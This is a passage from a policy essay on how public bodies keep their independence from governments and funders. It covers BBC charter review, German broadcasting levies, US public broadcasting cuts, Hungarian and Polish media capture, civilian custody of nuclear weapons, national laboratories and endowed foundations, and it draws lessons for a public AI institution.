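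Ministers also have a say over the BBC's board. The government runs the appointment process for five of the board's ten non-executive members: the chair and one member each for England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. The board, not the government, chooses the director general, who runs the BBC and is its editor-in-chief.

In November 2025 the BBC's director general, Tim Davie, and its head of news, Deborah Turness, resigned after a newspaper published a former adviser's memo accusing the corporation of bias. Among other things, the memo criticised a misleading edit of a speech by Donald Trump. Born and Lewis describe a public debate about whether political appointees on the board had forced them out. The edit was a real mistake, and the resignations would have looked much the same whether board members were defending standards or helping a party.

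The government can also forbid the BBC to broadcast particular material. In 1988 the Home Secretary used this power to ban the voices of people speaking for Sinn Féin and several other Irish organisations, and the BBC hired actors to read their words until the ban ended in 1994. But the BBC may tell its audience that it is under such an order, which makes the power hard to use secretly. An AI body should have the same right to disclose orders, because its work is much less visible than a news bulletin.

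### The charter review in 2026

The government planned to settle its proposals by the end of 2026 and have a new BBC charter in force on 1 January 2028. Lisa Nandy, the Culture Secretary, promised a "permanent charter". At a July hearing recorded in the Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), the Conservative MP Damian Hinds asked what would be permanent about it. Nandy said the BBC's right to exist would no longer be in question, but future governments would still renegotiate its remit, structure and funding every decade. Hinds replied that the BBC could not exist without funding.

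He had a point, but the change could still help the BBC in a negotiation. At present, if the two sides fail to agree, the BBC closes. Under a permanent charter the old terms might continue, so the BBC could more safely refuse a bad offer. This would depend on how the new charter sets the fee until the two sides agree. The Bank of England also has a permanent charter, but detailed legislation accompanies it, and a government that wants to change the Bank's powers has to get a bill through Parliament. The government has ruled out putting the BBC on a statutory footing.

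Nandy also wants ministers to stop appointing the four national members of the board, and she expects to give staff representatives seats. Ministers would still appoint the chair, because she thinks somebody has to answer to Parliament when the BBC gets into trouble. In October the same committee, now called the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee, used its *BBC Royal Charter Review* (2026) to call for an end to political appointments to the board. The BBC itself has asked for a clear and transparent process for all board appointments, including the chair. The chair matters most because, by Nandy's account, the chair selects the director general, with the board's approval.

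Money is proving harder. The 2025 consultation paper ruled out general taxation, a new tax on households and a levy on streaming companies. In November Stan (2026), in *UK streaming viewers may pay the BBC licence fee*, relayed a newspaper report that ministers planned to charge the full fee to people who use Netflix, Prime Video or Disney+. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told MPs the next day that the government had not decided, as Hibbs (2026), in *PM says BBC licence fee must be 'fair to everyone'*, reports, and a petition about the idea drew some 600,000 signatures. By 4 December the cabinet had split and the household levy was back under discussion, according to Timson (2026), in *Can Andy Burnham solve the BBC’s funding fix?*

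Timson also reports that the Trump administration opposed the streaming plan because it would harm American companies. A British AI body that charged a levy on American developers could expect the same objection.

Ministers can also strain a broadcaster's budget by giving it more to do. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee warned in September that any new duties must come with money or with permission to do less elsewhere (*Time for a “bold, confident and unapologetic” approach*, 2026). In *Public Media 2028*, Deegan proposes giving news a permanent endowment of £20 billion so that its funding no longer has to be negotiated with ministers.

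### How Germany sets the fee

In Germany the sixteen states are responsible for broadcasting. In 1961 the Federal Constitutional Court stopped Chancellor Konrad Adenauer from setting up a television company under federal control, and it has kept a close watch on politicians' influence ever since. Every household pays a levy, currently €18.36 a month, whether or not it owns a television. The level of the levy emerges in four steps:

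1. The broadcasters estimate how much they will need over the next four years to carry out the remit that the law gives them.
2. The KEF, a commission of sixteen independent experts, one named by each state, checks whether the estimates fit the remit and whether the broadcasters are spending economically. It does not judge the programmes.
3. The KEF recommends a monthly sum.
4. The sixteen state premiers put a figure into a treaty, which all sixteen state parliaments must ratify.

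The court has limited how far the premiers and parliaments can depart from the KEF's recommendations, which they could otherwise ignore. In 1994 it ruled that the states may set a different figure only for reasons unrelated to programming, chiefly that the levy would burden households too heavily or restrict their access to information. They must also give reasons that a court can check. In 2007 it ruled against the states for approving a rise of 88 cents when the KEF had recommended €1.09.

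The system was tested in December 2020, when Saxony-Anhalt blocked a levy increase for the whole country. The KEF had recommended raising the levy from €17.50 to €18.36, and the other fifteen states had agreed or were about to. In Saxony-Anhalt, the premier's Christian Democrats and the far-right AfD both opposed the increase and together had enough votes to defeat it, so the premier withdrew the bill before a vote. In July 2021 the court held that Saxony-Anhalt had violated the constitutional freedom of broadcasting, because a state could not depart from the recommendation alone and Saxony-Anhalt had given no adequate reason for doing so. The court put the higher levy into force itself until the states agreed on a new rule.

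Even so, the broadcasters went without the increase for more than six months. The states also missed a later deadline, leaving the levy at €18.36 in January 2025 when the KEF had recommended €18.94. The broadcasters had gone back to the court two months earlier.

Born and Lewis want Britain to set up an independent body like the KEF. When an MP put a similar idea to Nandy, she was cautious, arguing that politicians should answer for the fee because people are legally obliged to pay it, even if a future government might be hostile to the BBC. The German procedure partly meets this objection. Elected parliaments still define what the broadcasters are for and can refuse an increase that households cannot afford, but they cannot cut the money for other reasons or without stating a reason. The same arrangement could suit an AI body, although the cost of compute might change too quickly for a four-year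 estimate.

Germany also limits politicians' seats on the broadcasters' supervisory councils, which include members from churches, unions and other groups. In 2009 conservative politicians on the administrative council of ZDF, one of the two main television networks, blocked a new contract for its editor-in-chief, Nikolaus Brender. Two states challenged the rules on ZDF's councils in the Constitutional Court, which ruled in 2014 that people linked to the state, including party representatives, may hold at most a third of the seats on each council. They had held about 44% of the seats on ZDF's larger council. The court also barred governments from having a decisive influence over who fills the other seats, since ministers could otherwise get round the limit by choosing sympathetic church and union representatives. Members can still divide into informal party groups, as they had long done at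 ZDF.

### Taking back money already promised

In 1967 the US Congress created the Corporation for Public Broadcasting, a private nonprofit that passed federal money to local radio and television stations. The law barred federal officials from controlling it. Congress later began approving its funding two years ahead, so that a dispute over one programme would be less likely to affect the next budget.

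In the spring of 2025 President Trump tried to dismiss three of CPB's directors and ordered it to stop funding the networks NPR and PBS, which he accused of bias. CPB challenged the dismissals in court, arguing that it was not a government agency. That dispute mattered much less after July, when Congress cancelled about $1.1 billion that it had already approved for the next two years. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a determined minority, but a special procedure allows a simple majority to cancel spending at the president's request. The cancellation passed the Senate 51 to 48 and the House 216 to 213.

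The Corporation for Public Broadcasting (CPB) dismissed most of its staff by the end of September 2025, and in January 2026 its board voted to dissolve it rather than leave an unfunded organisation exposed to further political attack. An AI body might need a similar plan for its model weights, since a hostile government could use them even after the staff had left.

NPR and PBS survived because they had other income. PBS received only about 15% of its money from CPB but still cut its budget by 21%. Small rural stations depended on CPB far more. Foundations pledged about $37 million in emergency help, while Congress had withdrawn $535 million a year. Approving money in advance gives an institution time to plan, but the money is fairly safe only after the treasury has paid it out.

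### Hungary, Poland and the way back

Hungary's safeguards did not stop one party from choosing all of its media regulators. Viktor Orbán's Fidesz party won two-thirds of the seats in parliament in 2010 and created a Media Council whose members are elected by a two-thirds vote of parliament and serve for nine years. In most parliaments a two-thirds rule forces parties to compromise, but Fidesz had enough votes by itself and filled all five seats with its own nominees. Their long terms then protected them from being replaced by later parliaments.

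The new system put the staff of public radio, television and the national news agency under one fund, and the council's chair chose the fund's director. Nearly a thousand people lost their jobs in 2011. In a 2019 recording that Radio Free Europe later published, a senior editor told journalists that the organisation did not support the opposition. During the 2022 election campaign, public television gave the opposition's candidate for prime minister five minutes on air.

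Soon after taking office in 2015, Poland's Law and Justice party passed a law that ended the terms of the public broadcasters' managers and let a minister appoint new ones. The following year it gave that power to a new National Media Council, which it controlled. The Constitutional Tribunal ruled in December 2016 that the government had unlawfully bypassed an older broadcasting council that had a role under the constitution, but the government left the new system in place.

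When Donald Tusk's coalition took over in December 2023, it wanted to make public television (TVP) impartial again. But President Andrzej Duda, an ally of Law and Justice, could veto any change to the law, and the National Media Council's members had years left to serve. So the culture minister used ordinary company law. The state owned all the shares in TVP, and the minister, acting as shareholder, dismissed its managers. TVP's news channel went off the air, and Law and Justice politicians occupied the building. After Duda vetoed money for the public broadcasters, the minister put them into liquidation, which allowed him to appoint liquidators to run them. TVP kept broadcasting but was still formally in liquidation well into 2025.

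Supporters of the dismissals argued that the tribunal's 2016 ruling had left the National Media Council without lawful authority, and that waiting would have kept a propaganda channel running at public expense. But the Helsinki Foundation for Human Rights, a Polish group that had criticised the earlier takeover, also had serious doubts about the new government's methods. The next government can use the same company law to dismiss TVP's managers again. Poland shows that rules against dismissal protect loyalists as well as independent officials. A new AI body would be safer if its founding law specified who may remove unlawfully appointed leaders, and how.

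Article 5 of the European Media Freedom Act, which has applied since August 2025, requires EU member states to ensure that public broadcasters are editorially independent. States must appoint the broadcasters' leaders through open procedures and for long enough terms. They may dismiss a leader early only in exceptional cases, and must give reasons and allow the leader to go to court. Funding must be adequate and predictable, and an independent body must monitor compliance.

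Enforcement has been slow so far. The European Commission opened a case against Hungary in December 2025, but such cases begin with a formal letter and can take years to reach the EU's Court of Justice. The article also leaves governments some room to end a director general's term early without a dismissal. Slovakia did this in July 2024, before the article applied, by abolishing its public broadcaster and creating another. A judge would now have to decide whether such a move evades the rule.

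### Laws and journalists

Before his work on regulators with Koop, the political scientist Chris Hanretty studied the same problem at public broadcasters. In a 2010 article he compared 36 broadcasters around the world, using the careers of their chief executives to infer how independent each one actually was, as he and Koop later did for regulators. His book *Public Broadcasting and Political Interference* (2011) adds histories of the broadcasters in Britain, Ireland, Sweden, Denmark, Italy and Spain.

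Hanretty found that both legal protection and the size of a country's market for news helped keep public broadcasters independent. Where many people bought newspapers, journalists had already formed a profession with its own associations and news agencies, and early broadcasters adopted its standards. The BBC's first bulletins came from Reuters and other agencies, and Sweden's radio news came from an agency that the newspapers owned. In Italy, by contrast, the main news agency had become a mouthpiece for the Fascist government. Journalists who shared professional norms could recognise an improper order and resist it together.

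Hanretty studied only 36 broadcasters, so he could not easily separate the effect of newspaper sales from that of other features of rich, settled democracies. His measure, the departure of chief executives, is also an indirect sign of what happens in a newsroom. Still, his explanation fits Carpenter's view that agencies earn much of their independence. Born and Lewis's collection contains a similar argument that the Swiss public broadcaster's roots in civil society helped it win two referendums.

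AI testing is a much younger profession than journalism was when broadcasting began. Many testers work for the companies whose models need testing, or may want to later. Public funding for training, shared standards and jobs outside those companies might therefore protect a testing body's independence as much as another clause in its statute would.

### A BBC for AI

An essay from Chatham House, the London foreign-policy institute, proposes a "British AI Corporation" modelled on the BBC. It cites the BBC's founding in 1922, when Britain wanted the economic benefits of radio but distrusted the commercial boom in the United States. The early BBC took a share of the price of every radio set sold, so it had a reason to find uses for radio that people wanted. It also had a public mission to "inform, educate and entertain". The new corporation would have a charter, about £250 million to start with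 and cheap access to public computing. It would build AI systems for the public and government departments, and be funded mainly by the income from their use.

The early history supports this proposal less than the essay suggests. The BBC began in 1922 as a private company owned by radio manufacturers. Many listeners avoided the charge by building their own sets, and within a few years the company depended on the licence fee instead. It became a public corporation under a Royal Charter only in 1927.

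The early BBC was not very independent either. During the General Strike of 1926, Winston Churchill wanted the government to take it over. The cabinet decided against it, and the BBC's head, John Reith, wrote in his diary that ministers "know that they can trust us not to be really impartial". The BBC's founding is better evidence that a public body can help spread a new technology than that it can resist government pressure.

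Income from users would make the AI corporation less dependent on grants, but the government could become one of its biggest customers. A minister who could not dismiss the board might still cancel a contract. The corporation would also get its computing only if it kept to its mission, and the essay doesn't settle who would judge whether it had. It also doesn't explain who would appoint the board, a question that has caused much trouble at the BBC.

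Demos, which wants a stronger charter for the BBC, also points out that the BBC used to develop and own much of the technology that carried its programmes. It now depends on devices, app stores and platforms that mostly belong to American companies. The BBC's charter gives it no control over them. A public AI body that rented its chips or licensed its model would have this problem from the start.

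## How have national laboratories dealt with the military?

A national laboratory is a research centre that a government owns or pays for, usually because the work is too expensive or too secret for a university or a company. Several American laboratories grew out of the Manhattan Project, the army's wartime programme to build the atomic bomb. After the war, Congress gave ownership of the bombs, the material inside them and the plants that made that material to a civilian commission. This is the closest precedent for a civilian body holding something that every armed force wants.

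### A civilian owner for the bomb

By October 1945, the War Department had prepared the May-Johnson bill, which would have created a part-time governing board and allowed serving officers to sit on it and to fill the two full-time jobs beneath it. Many Manhattan Project scientists campaigned against the bill as a military takeover. Wellerstein (2012), in *The Custody Dispute Over the Bomb*, considers that description not entirely true. The bill failed, and Congress passed the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* instead.

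The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 set up the Atomic Energy Commission, with five full-time members on staggered terms. The president appointed them with the Senate's consent and could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The commission took over the existing bombs and became the sole owner of the country's fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that make a bomb explode.

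The armed forces kept several ways to influence the US Atomic Energy Commission. A serving officer had to run its Division of Military Application. The commission also had to consult a Military Liaison Committee on anything the committee thought relevant to weapons, and if the committee objected to a decision, the secretaries of war and the navy could appeal to the president. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put "the common defense and security" above all its civilian aims, whereas the founding convention of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, excludes military work.

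Most important, the president could order the commission to hand weapons to the armed forces whenever he thought national defence required it. He needed neither a vote in Congress nor the commissioners' agreement. The removal rules protected the commissioners' jobs but not their control of the bombs, because the president could have the bombs transferred without dismissing anyone.

### How the military got the bombs

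The armed forces asked for the bombs within a year of the commission's start. The United States had about 13 in the spring of 1947, none of them assembled. The officers argued that troops who would have to use the weapon should have experience handling it, and that one chain of command should control both the troops and the bombs. The commission replied that the bombs were complicated and needed constant inspection by people who could also improve them. Its chairman, David Lilienthal, also wanted to keep the bombs because, according to Wellerstein's reading of his journals, he strongly feared that the military was too eager to use them.

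Both sides put their case to President Harry Truman in a fifteen-minute meeting on 21 July 1948, four weeks into the Soviet blockade of Berlin. According to Lilienthal's notes, *Meeting with the President* (1948), the army secretary, Kenneth Royall, complained that 98% of the money for atomic energy had gone on weapons, which made no sense "if we aren't going to use them". Lilienthal thought this would hardly reassure a president who wondered whether to trust the military with the bomb. Another note of the meeting, *Meeting at the White House* (1948), records Truman's answer that the responsibility for using the bomb was his and he intended to keep it.

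Truman refused the transfer. In his formal reply, he cited public policy, the close link between custody and weapons research, the efficiency of the existing system and the state of the world. He was blunter in private, telling the meeting that the bomb was not an ordinary military weapon because it "is used to wipe out women and children and unarmed people", according to President and the Bomb's *Presidential unilateral nuclear use authority under Truman*.

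The refusal lasted less than two years. The dates and reasons below come mainly from *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978), a formerly top-secret account by the Pentagon's atomic energy office.

| Date | What the military received | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 1950 | Bombs without their nuclear cores, first for training and then for Britain, Guam and aircraft carriers | Practice for assembly crews; after war began in Korea, faster first strikes and less strain on air transport |
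| April 1951 | Nine complete weapons for Guam | Readiness during the Korean War |
| September 1952 | Agreement in principle that it should hold all weapons abroad, and enough at home to be ready for war | "Operational flexibility" |
| June 1953 | Cores to match the bombs already on ships and at bases that the United States fully controlled | Readiness |
| April 1956 | Automatic transfer of every finished weapon in a defence emergency | A practice alert in 1955 had revealed serious delays |
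| February 1959 | All weapons deployed with the forces, including the largest; about 82% of the stockpile | The Joint Chiefs of Staff had asked again, and the commission agreed |
| February 1967 | The remaining reserve, about 6% of the stockpile | The commission saw no further purpose in custody, and giving it up saved 36 posts and $293,000 a year |

The commission's custody of the bombs had weakened well before the transfers. By 1950 one of its main storage sites had eleven commission employees and about 500 military personnel. The military inspected and maintained the bombs because the commission had too few employees to do it. In 1951 Gordon Dean, who succeeded Lilienthal, somehow learned that the Joint Chiefs had asked for complete weapons. He telephoned the White House, but Truman had already decided. By then at least one commissioner thought custody was "an empty concept".

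The commission kept the largest bombs longest, at first under civilian custodians who travelled on warships. That proved impractical, so from 1956 the commission named the ships' captains and the commanders of bomber bases as its representatives. The bombs still formally belonged to a civilian agency, but the officers who would use them now also guarded them on its behalf.

Wellerstein gives three connected causes for the shift away from civilian custody of nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union got the bomb and the Cold War grew more dangerous, so speed mattered more. Later commissioners fought less hard than Lilienthal, who had believed that an agency's first years determine what it can do later. Designers also began to seal the core inside the weapon, which made it impossible to store the two separately. Wellerstein adds that designers could have kept the core separate if civilian custody had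 still been the priority.

The president kept the authority to use the bombs after the commission lost custody of them. A policy of September 1948 reserved the decision for him, and in the 1960s the government began fitting weapons in Europe with locks that needed a code. Peter Feaver's *Guarding the guardians* describes a shift from "assertive" to "delegative" civilian control under Dwight Eisenhower, followed by a partial return around 1960. Civilian control therefore survived in one sense, but it became the control of one elected person, with no independent institution between him and the military.

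An AI body could lose custody of its model with less warning. A bomb can be in only one place, so the commission knew how many it had left. If a military received a copy of a model's weights, the civilian body would still have its own and might look as independent as before. The body would be safer running the model on its own computers and giving the military a connection that the body could cut off, much as the commission kept the cores in 1950. But the military would probably want a copy for secret networks that have no outside connection, and it could repeat the old argument about readiness.

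### The advice against the hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. Some American scientists, above all the physicist Edward Teller, wanted to respond with a crash programme for a hydrogen bomb. The commission consulted its General Advisory Committee, nine civilians whom the president appointed for six-year terms. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had run Los Alamos during the war, chaired the committee. Eight members met at the end of October, and none supported the programme.

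The General Advisory Committee (1949) gave the hydrogen bomb, or "Super", a better than even chance of success within five years, though only a test explosion could confirm that a design worked. The committee believed that a working design would have almost no limit to its power and would kill civilians on a huge scale. Six members wanted the United States to renounce it outright, since the existing bombs would be enough to retaliate with even if the Soviets built a Super. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called it "an evil thing considered in any light" but wanted the renunciation to depend on the Soviet response. The same report asked for studies of how to produce more fissile material and for more work on battlefield atomic weapons, so the committee was not opposing nuclear weapons in general.

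The commissioners then split three to two. Their memorandum to Truman, the Atomic Energy Commission's *Development of a “Super” Bomb* (1949), explains that they usually decided themselves which weapons to develop, after consulting the Pentagon, but that this decision belonged to the president. Lilienthal and two colleagues advised against developing the bomb. Dean and Lewis Strauss wanted to approach Moscow in secret first, and to develop it if that failed and the Pentagon agreed.

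The Joint Chiefs and the leaders of the congressional committee on atomic energy wanted the bomb. On 31 January 1950 Truman met Lilienthal and the secretaries of state and defence for about seven minutes, then announced that the work would continue.

The advisers were independent in that nobody had prevented them from giving unwelcome advice. They had no power over the decision, but an elected president probably should make a decision of that kind. Secrecy was a greater problem. The committee had asked the government to declassify enough information for a public debate, but its own report stayed secret until the 1970s. Barkow counts the ability to publish embarrassing information among an agency's political tools, and these advisers lacked it.

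Herbert York, a physicist who had directed a weapons laboratory, reviewed the report after its release and mostly agreed with its advice, which he called basically correct in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*. On the technical side, the design Teller was promoting in 1949 never worked. He and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a different one in 1951, and Oppenheimer then dropped his opposition. The report's political hopes look less sound, because Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, later wrote that Stalin would have treated American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness.

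### A second laboratory and a security hearing

Teller thought Los Alamos was too slow and campaigned for a rival laboratory. The General Advisory Committee objected several times that a second laboratory would draw people away from Los Alamos. Teller then won over the air force, whose leaders indicated that they might set up their own. The commission then agreed to a second laboratory, which opened at Livermore, California, in September 1952 with York in charge.

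Los Alamos exploded the first full-scale hydrogen device two months later without Livermore's help, and Livermore's own first tests fizzled. The advisers had a good case against a second laboratory, but a military customer with money had bypassed them. A defence ministry that disliked an AI institute's findings could likewise pay for a second institute. The rivalry did have one lasting benefit, which was that each laboratory's scientists could check the other's designs. Few outsiders had the clearance or knowledge to do so.

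Oppenheimer left the committee in 1952 but remained a consultant to the commission. In November 1953 a former congressional aide wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. Eisenhower ordered an end to Oppenheimer's access to secrets, and Strauss, by then the commission's chairman, suspended his security clearance. A three-member board held a closed hearing in the spring of 1954, while the FBI listened to Oppenheimer's conversations with his lawyers and passed reports to Strauss.

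The board found Oppenheimer loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance, and its majority held his conduct over the hydrogen bomb against him. The commission agreed, four to one. Its majority cited his character and associations, including lies he had told security officers in 1943, and said it was not punishing his opinions. The case had some basis, since he had admitted the lies. But the government had known about them for years, and his consultancy was due to end the day after the commission's decision anyway. In 2022 the energy secretary, Jennifer Granholm, vacated the decision because the process had been unfair.

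The hearing showed that the usual rule against dismissal does little to protect people who need a clearance to do their jobs, since the government can revoke the clearance without firing them. American courts rarely help, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that decisions about clearances belong mainly to the executive. An AI body that worked with classified models would have this weakness at every level of its staff. It could reduce the danger by keeping some senior staff on unclassified work and by asking for an outside appeal before anyone lost access.

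### Who owns, employs and pays

The Manhattan Project had hired universities and companies to run its laboratories and plants, and the 1946 act let the commission keep doing so. It required contractors that produced fissile material to accept frequent inspections and the commission's security rules. It also barred the commission from writing research contracts that stopped scientists from sharing their results, unless another law made the results secret.

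Sixteen of the Energy Department's seventeen national laboratories still work this way. They are contractor-operated laboratories, which a government owns and an outside organisation runs under contract. At Los Alamos the roles divide as follows:

- **Owner.** The federal government owns the land, the buildings and the equipment.
- **Employer.** The staff work for Triad National Security, a company formed by the research nonprofit Battelle, the University of California and Texas A&M University. They are not civil servants.
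- **Customer.** The National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department responsible for warheads, sets most of the work and pays for it. It also grades Triad every year, and the grade affects Triad's fee.

These sixteen are also federally funded research and development centres, a legal category with its own rules on conflicts of interest. Such a centre may see more of the government's plans and of companies' confidential data than an ordinary contractor. In return, it must act objectively and independently in the public interest, disclose its affairs to its sponsoring agency, and avoid competing with private firms for most federal work. The agency reviews the need for the centre at least every five years.

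These rules could suit an AI testing body well, because it would need access to companies' secrets and independence from their influence. But the rules mainly guard against commercial interests. They offer little protection from the sponsor, which writes the tasks, approves the choice of director and can give the contract to someone else.

### Does the contract protect scientific judgement?

Defenders of the system say the government decides what the laboratories should do and lets them decide how to do it, which is similar to the distinction between goal and instrument independence at central banks. Ministers cannot easily dismiss a scientist who works for a university, and the operator can hire faster and pay more than a government department.

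A commission ordered by Congress reported in 2015 that trust between the Energy Department and many of its laboratories had broken down, and that officials, who were supposed to decide only what work the laboratories did, increasingly prescribed how they did it too. A laboratory's operator may also have little will to resist. In 1990 most of the University of California professors who voted in a ballot wanted the university to give up its weapons laboratories, but its governing board renewed the contracts.

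Events at Livermore in 1983 are even harder to reconcile with the idea that the contract protects scientists. Teller told the White House science adviser that an X-ray laser for shooting down missiles was ready for engineering, though it never became a weapon. Roy Woodruff, who ran the laboratory's weapons programme, thought Teller's claim was badly wrong and drafted a correction, but Livermore's director would not let him send it. At the time, the laboratory stood to receive a great deal of money from President Ronald Reagan's missile defence plan.

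The laboratories have sometimes opposed a president, but in ways that served their own interests. In 1978 the directors of Los Alamos and Livermore met Jimmy Carter and argued against the complete nuclear test ban he was trying to negotiate. Carter did not get his treaty, and the Los Alamos director later took some of the credit. Norris Bradbury, who had retired after running Los Alamos for 25 years, joined two other weapons experts in writing to Carter that the stockpile could stay reliable without tests. The United States stopped testing in 1992, and the laboratories have vouched for the weapons ever since, which suggests that Bradbury was right. The serving directors may have been sincere, but unlike Bradbury they were running institutions that depended on weapons work.

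Congress has since given the directors better protection than the contract does. The directors must report each year on the condition of the warheads, and the secretaries of energy and defence must pass the reports to the president unchanged. The law also forbids officials to punish or restrain a director for giving the president or Congress a professional view of the stockpile. An AI testing body could adopt both rules almost word for word. The rules protect directors who answer a defined technical question honestly, but the customer still chooses most of what they are asked.

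The commission offered less protection over time. Congress abolished it in 1974, partly because it both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. The laboratories passed to a temporary agency and then, in 1977, to the new Energy Department, whose secretary the president can dismiss at will.

### The Genesis Mission

In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which uses the national laboratories for large-scale AI research. It aims to double scientific productivity within a decade (Zhang, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, 2026). It drew more than 5,000 proposals in its first year (EconoTimes, *Nvidia says Genesis Mission has launched hundreds of projects*, 2026). By October 2026 the Department of Energy had chosen 297 projects (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026). That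 month's awards included $159 million for second-phase projects (Graham, *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*, 2026).

The laboratories bring supercomputers, decades of experimental data (some of it secret) and scientists who understand it, but they rely on companies for the most capable general-purpose models. In 2025 OpenAI agreed to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a Los Alamos supercomputer, for researchers at the three weapons laboratories to use in classified work. Livermore offered Anthropic's Claude to about 10,000 employees the same year. In December 2025 the Energy Department signed agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. Nvidia has committed computing resources and expertise.

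The laboratories therefore hold AI capability mainly through privileged access, on terms they only partly control. Anthropic's later dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of Claude shows that a laboratory could lose access to a model because of a dispute it had no part in. There may also be a conflict of interest, because specialists from the nuclear weapons agency have tested Anthropic's models for dangerous nuclear knowledge, and their findings could be awkward for a company whose products the laboratories use.

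Darío Gil, the Energy Department's under secretary for science, directs the Genesis Mission. He is a political appointee, and no board whose members serve fixed terms stands between him and the president. Gil disputes reports that his office was diverting other research money to the mission. Whether or not the reports are true, the laboratories have little formal power to stop a sponsor from changing its priorities.

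The Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026) lists national security among the Genesis Mission's purposes, beside energy and basic science. The public projects look mostly civilian so far, even at the weapons laboratories. Horwath (2026) reports in *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump’s Genesis Mission* that Los Alamos and Sandia lead 13 of them, on subjects such as fusion, nuclear fuel and critical minerals. But a list of public awards would not include classified work, and the model on Venado was meant for classified work from the start. Nothing in the mission's structure would prevent the defence share from growing, and outsiders would struggle to notice if it did.

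## What does an endowment protect?

The American weapons laboratories found it hard to refuse a sponsor that paid them every year. An endowment removes that difficulty. A donor or a government provides capital once, and the institution invests it and pays for its work from the returns. A minister who dislikes the work then has no yearly grant to cut. But the minister may still be able to choose the trustees, tax the returns or change charity law, and the trustees have their own interests.

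### How much capital a budget needs

If an institution spends a share r of its capital each year (the payout rate), an annual budget of C needs capital of C/r. At a payout rate of 4%, the sums are:

| Annual budget | Capital needed |
|---|---|
| $100 million | $2.5 billion |
| $1 billion | $25 billion |
| $20 billion | $500 billion |

Trustees who want the fund to last cannot set r as high as they like. Suppose the investments earn i a year after inflation, and the institution's costs rise h a year faster than inflation. The capital K must then also grow by h a year to keep up, so the returns have to cover both that growth and the budget:

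iK = hK + C, which gives K = C/(i − h)

If an endowment earns 4% a year after inflation and costs rise with inflation, it needs $25 billion to fund a $1 billion annual budget indefinitely. If costs rise two points faster than inflation, it needs $50 billion. If they rise four points faster, no endowment is large enough. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to endow an institution that trains frontier models.

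A fund that is allowed to spend its capital is much cheaper. At the same 4% return and with steady costs, about $8.1 billion pays for $1 billion a year for ten years, and $13.6 billion pays for twenty. But the institution becomes less independent as the balance falls, because it has to start asking for more money.

### Wellcome, Howard Hughes and Nesta

The Wellcome Trust, a London charity that funds health research, has no grant for a minister to threaten, but it is exposed to the stock market. It had investments of £39.9 billion in September 2025 and had spent £1.92 billion on its charitable work over the previous year, according to Civil Society's *Wellcome’s investments near £40bn as charitable spending rises* (2026). That was about 5.4% of its £35.7 billion in funds after debts, which it could afford because its investments had returned 6.4% after inflation. Two years earlier, it had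 reported its lowest return since 2008, and its portfolio had shrunk by £1 billion (Civil Society's *Wellcome’s investments rebound to £37.6bn after £1bn drop* (2025)).

The Wellcome Trust depended on a single company for its first fifty years. Henry Wellcome's will created the trust in 1936 and gave it all the shares in his drug business, whose dividends were small for much of that time. The trust sold about a quarter of the shares in 1986, cut its stake to about 40% in 1992, and sold the rest to Glaxo in 1995. The sales spread its risk and removed a conflict of interest, since a charity funded by one drug company's profits has a reason to prefer research that suits the company. The OpenAI Foundation, whose wealth is mostly a stake in OpenAI, resembles the Wellcome Trust before the sales.

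The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) employs biomedical scientists at universities across the United States. Pipeline Road's *Howard Hughes Medical Institute* puts its investments at $27.3 billion in August 2025 and its expenses for the year at $1.05 billion. Impala's *Howard Hughes Medical Institute* lists no income from government grants in 2024 or 2025.

HHMI's early history shows that trustees can themselves be a risk to an endowed institution. The aviation tycoon Howard Hughes founded it in 1953, gave it all of Hughes Aircraft, a large military contractor, and made himself the only trustee. For two decades it spent modestly on medicine while tax officials questioned whether it was a charity or a way for Hughes to avoid tax. Hughes died in 1976, a Delaware court appointed a proper board in 1984, and the new trustees sold the company to General Motors the next year for about $5 billion.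 HHMI's *2011 Annual Report* explains that the institute must now spend at least 3.5% of its endowment each year directly on medical research. A rule like that stops trustees from hoarding the money, though they still decide which research to fund.

Parliament created Nesta, a British innovation agency, in 1998 as a public body with a £200 million endowment from the National Lottery. Ministers appointed its trustees. In October 2010 a new government that was abolishing public bodies to save money decided to turn Nesta into a charity, and the endowment was transferred to the charity in April 2012. Nesta's board now chooses its own members. This made Nesta more independent, but only because a government was willing to give up control. Nesta is also small, with capital in the hundreds of millions of pounds. At a 4% payout, each £100 million supports £4 million of work a year, which might pay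 for a small team of AI testers but not for many chips.

### Sweden's attempt to put money out of reach

In 1984 a Social Democratic government in Sweden set up five wage-earner funds, which bought shares in Swedish companies with money from a profits tax and a payroll charge. Business leaders saw them as a step towards socialism. The centre-right parties abolished them after winning the 1991 election, which left about 20 billion kronor to dispose of. *From Marxist Venture to Venture Capitalists* (Westerberg, 2022) describes how the new government hurried to disperse the money before the 1994 election so that the Social Democrats could not bring the funds back. Most of the money went into research and some into venture capital.

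The government put much of the research money into foundations. Under Swedish law a foundation has no owner. The founder sets property aside for a stated purpose and then has no say beyond what the charter provides. Eklund (2019), in *Stiftelserna ett kvartssekel*, writes that the education ministry chose this form largely to block a Social Democratic reversal. (Eklund, an economist, had worked for the government that created the wage-earner funds and later sat on two of the foundations' boards.)

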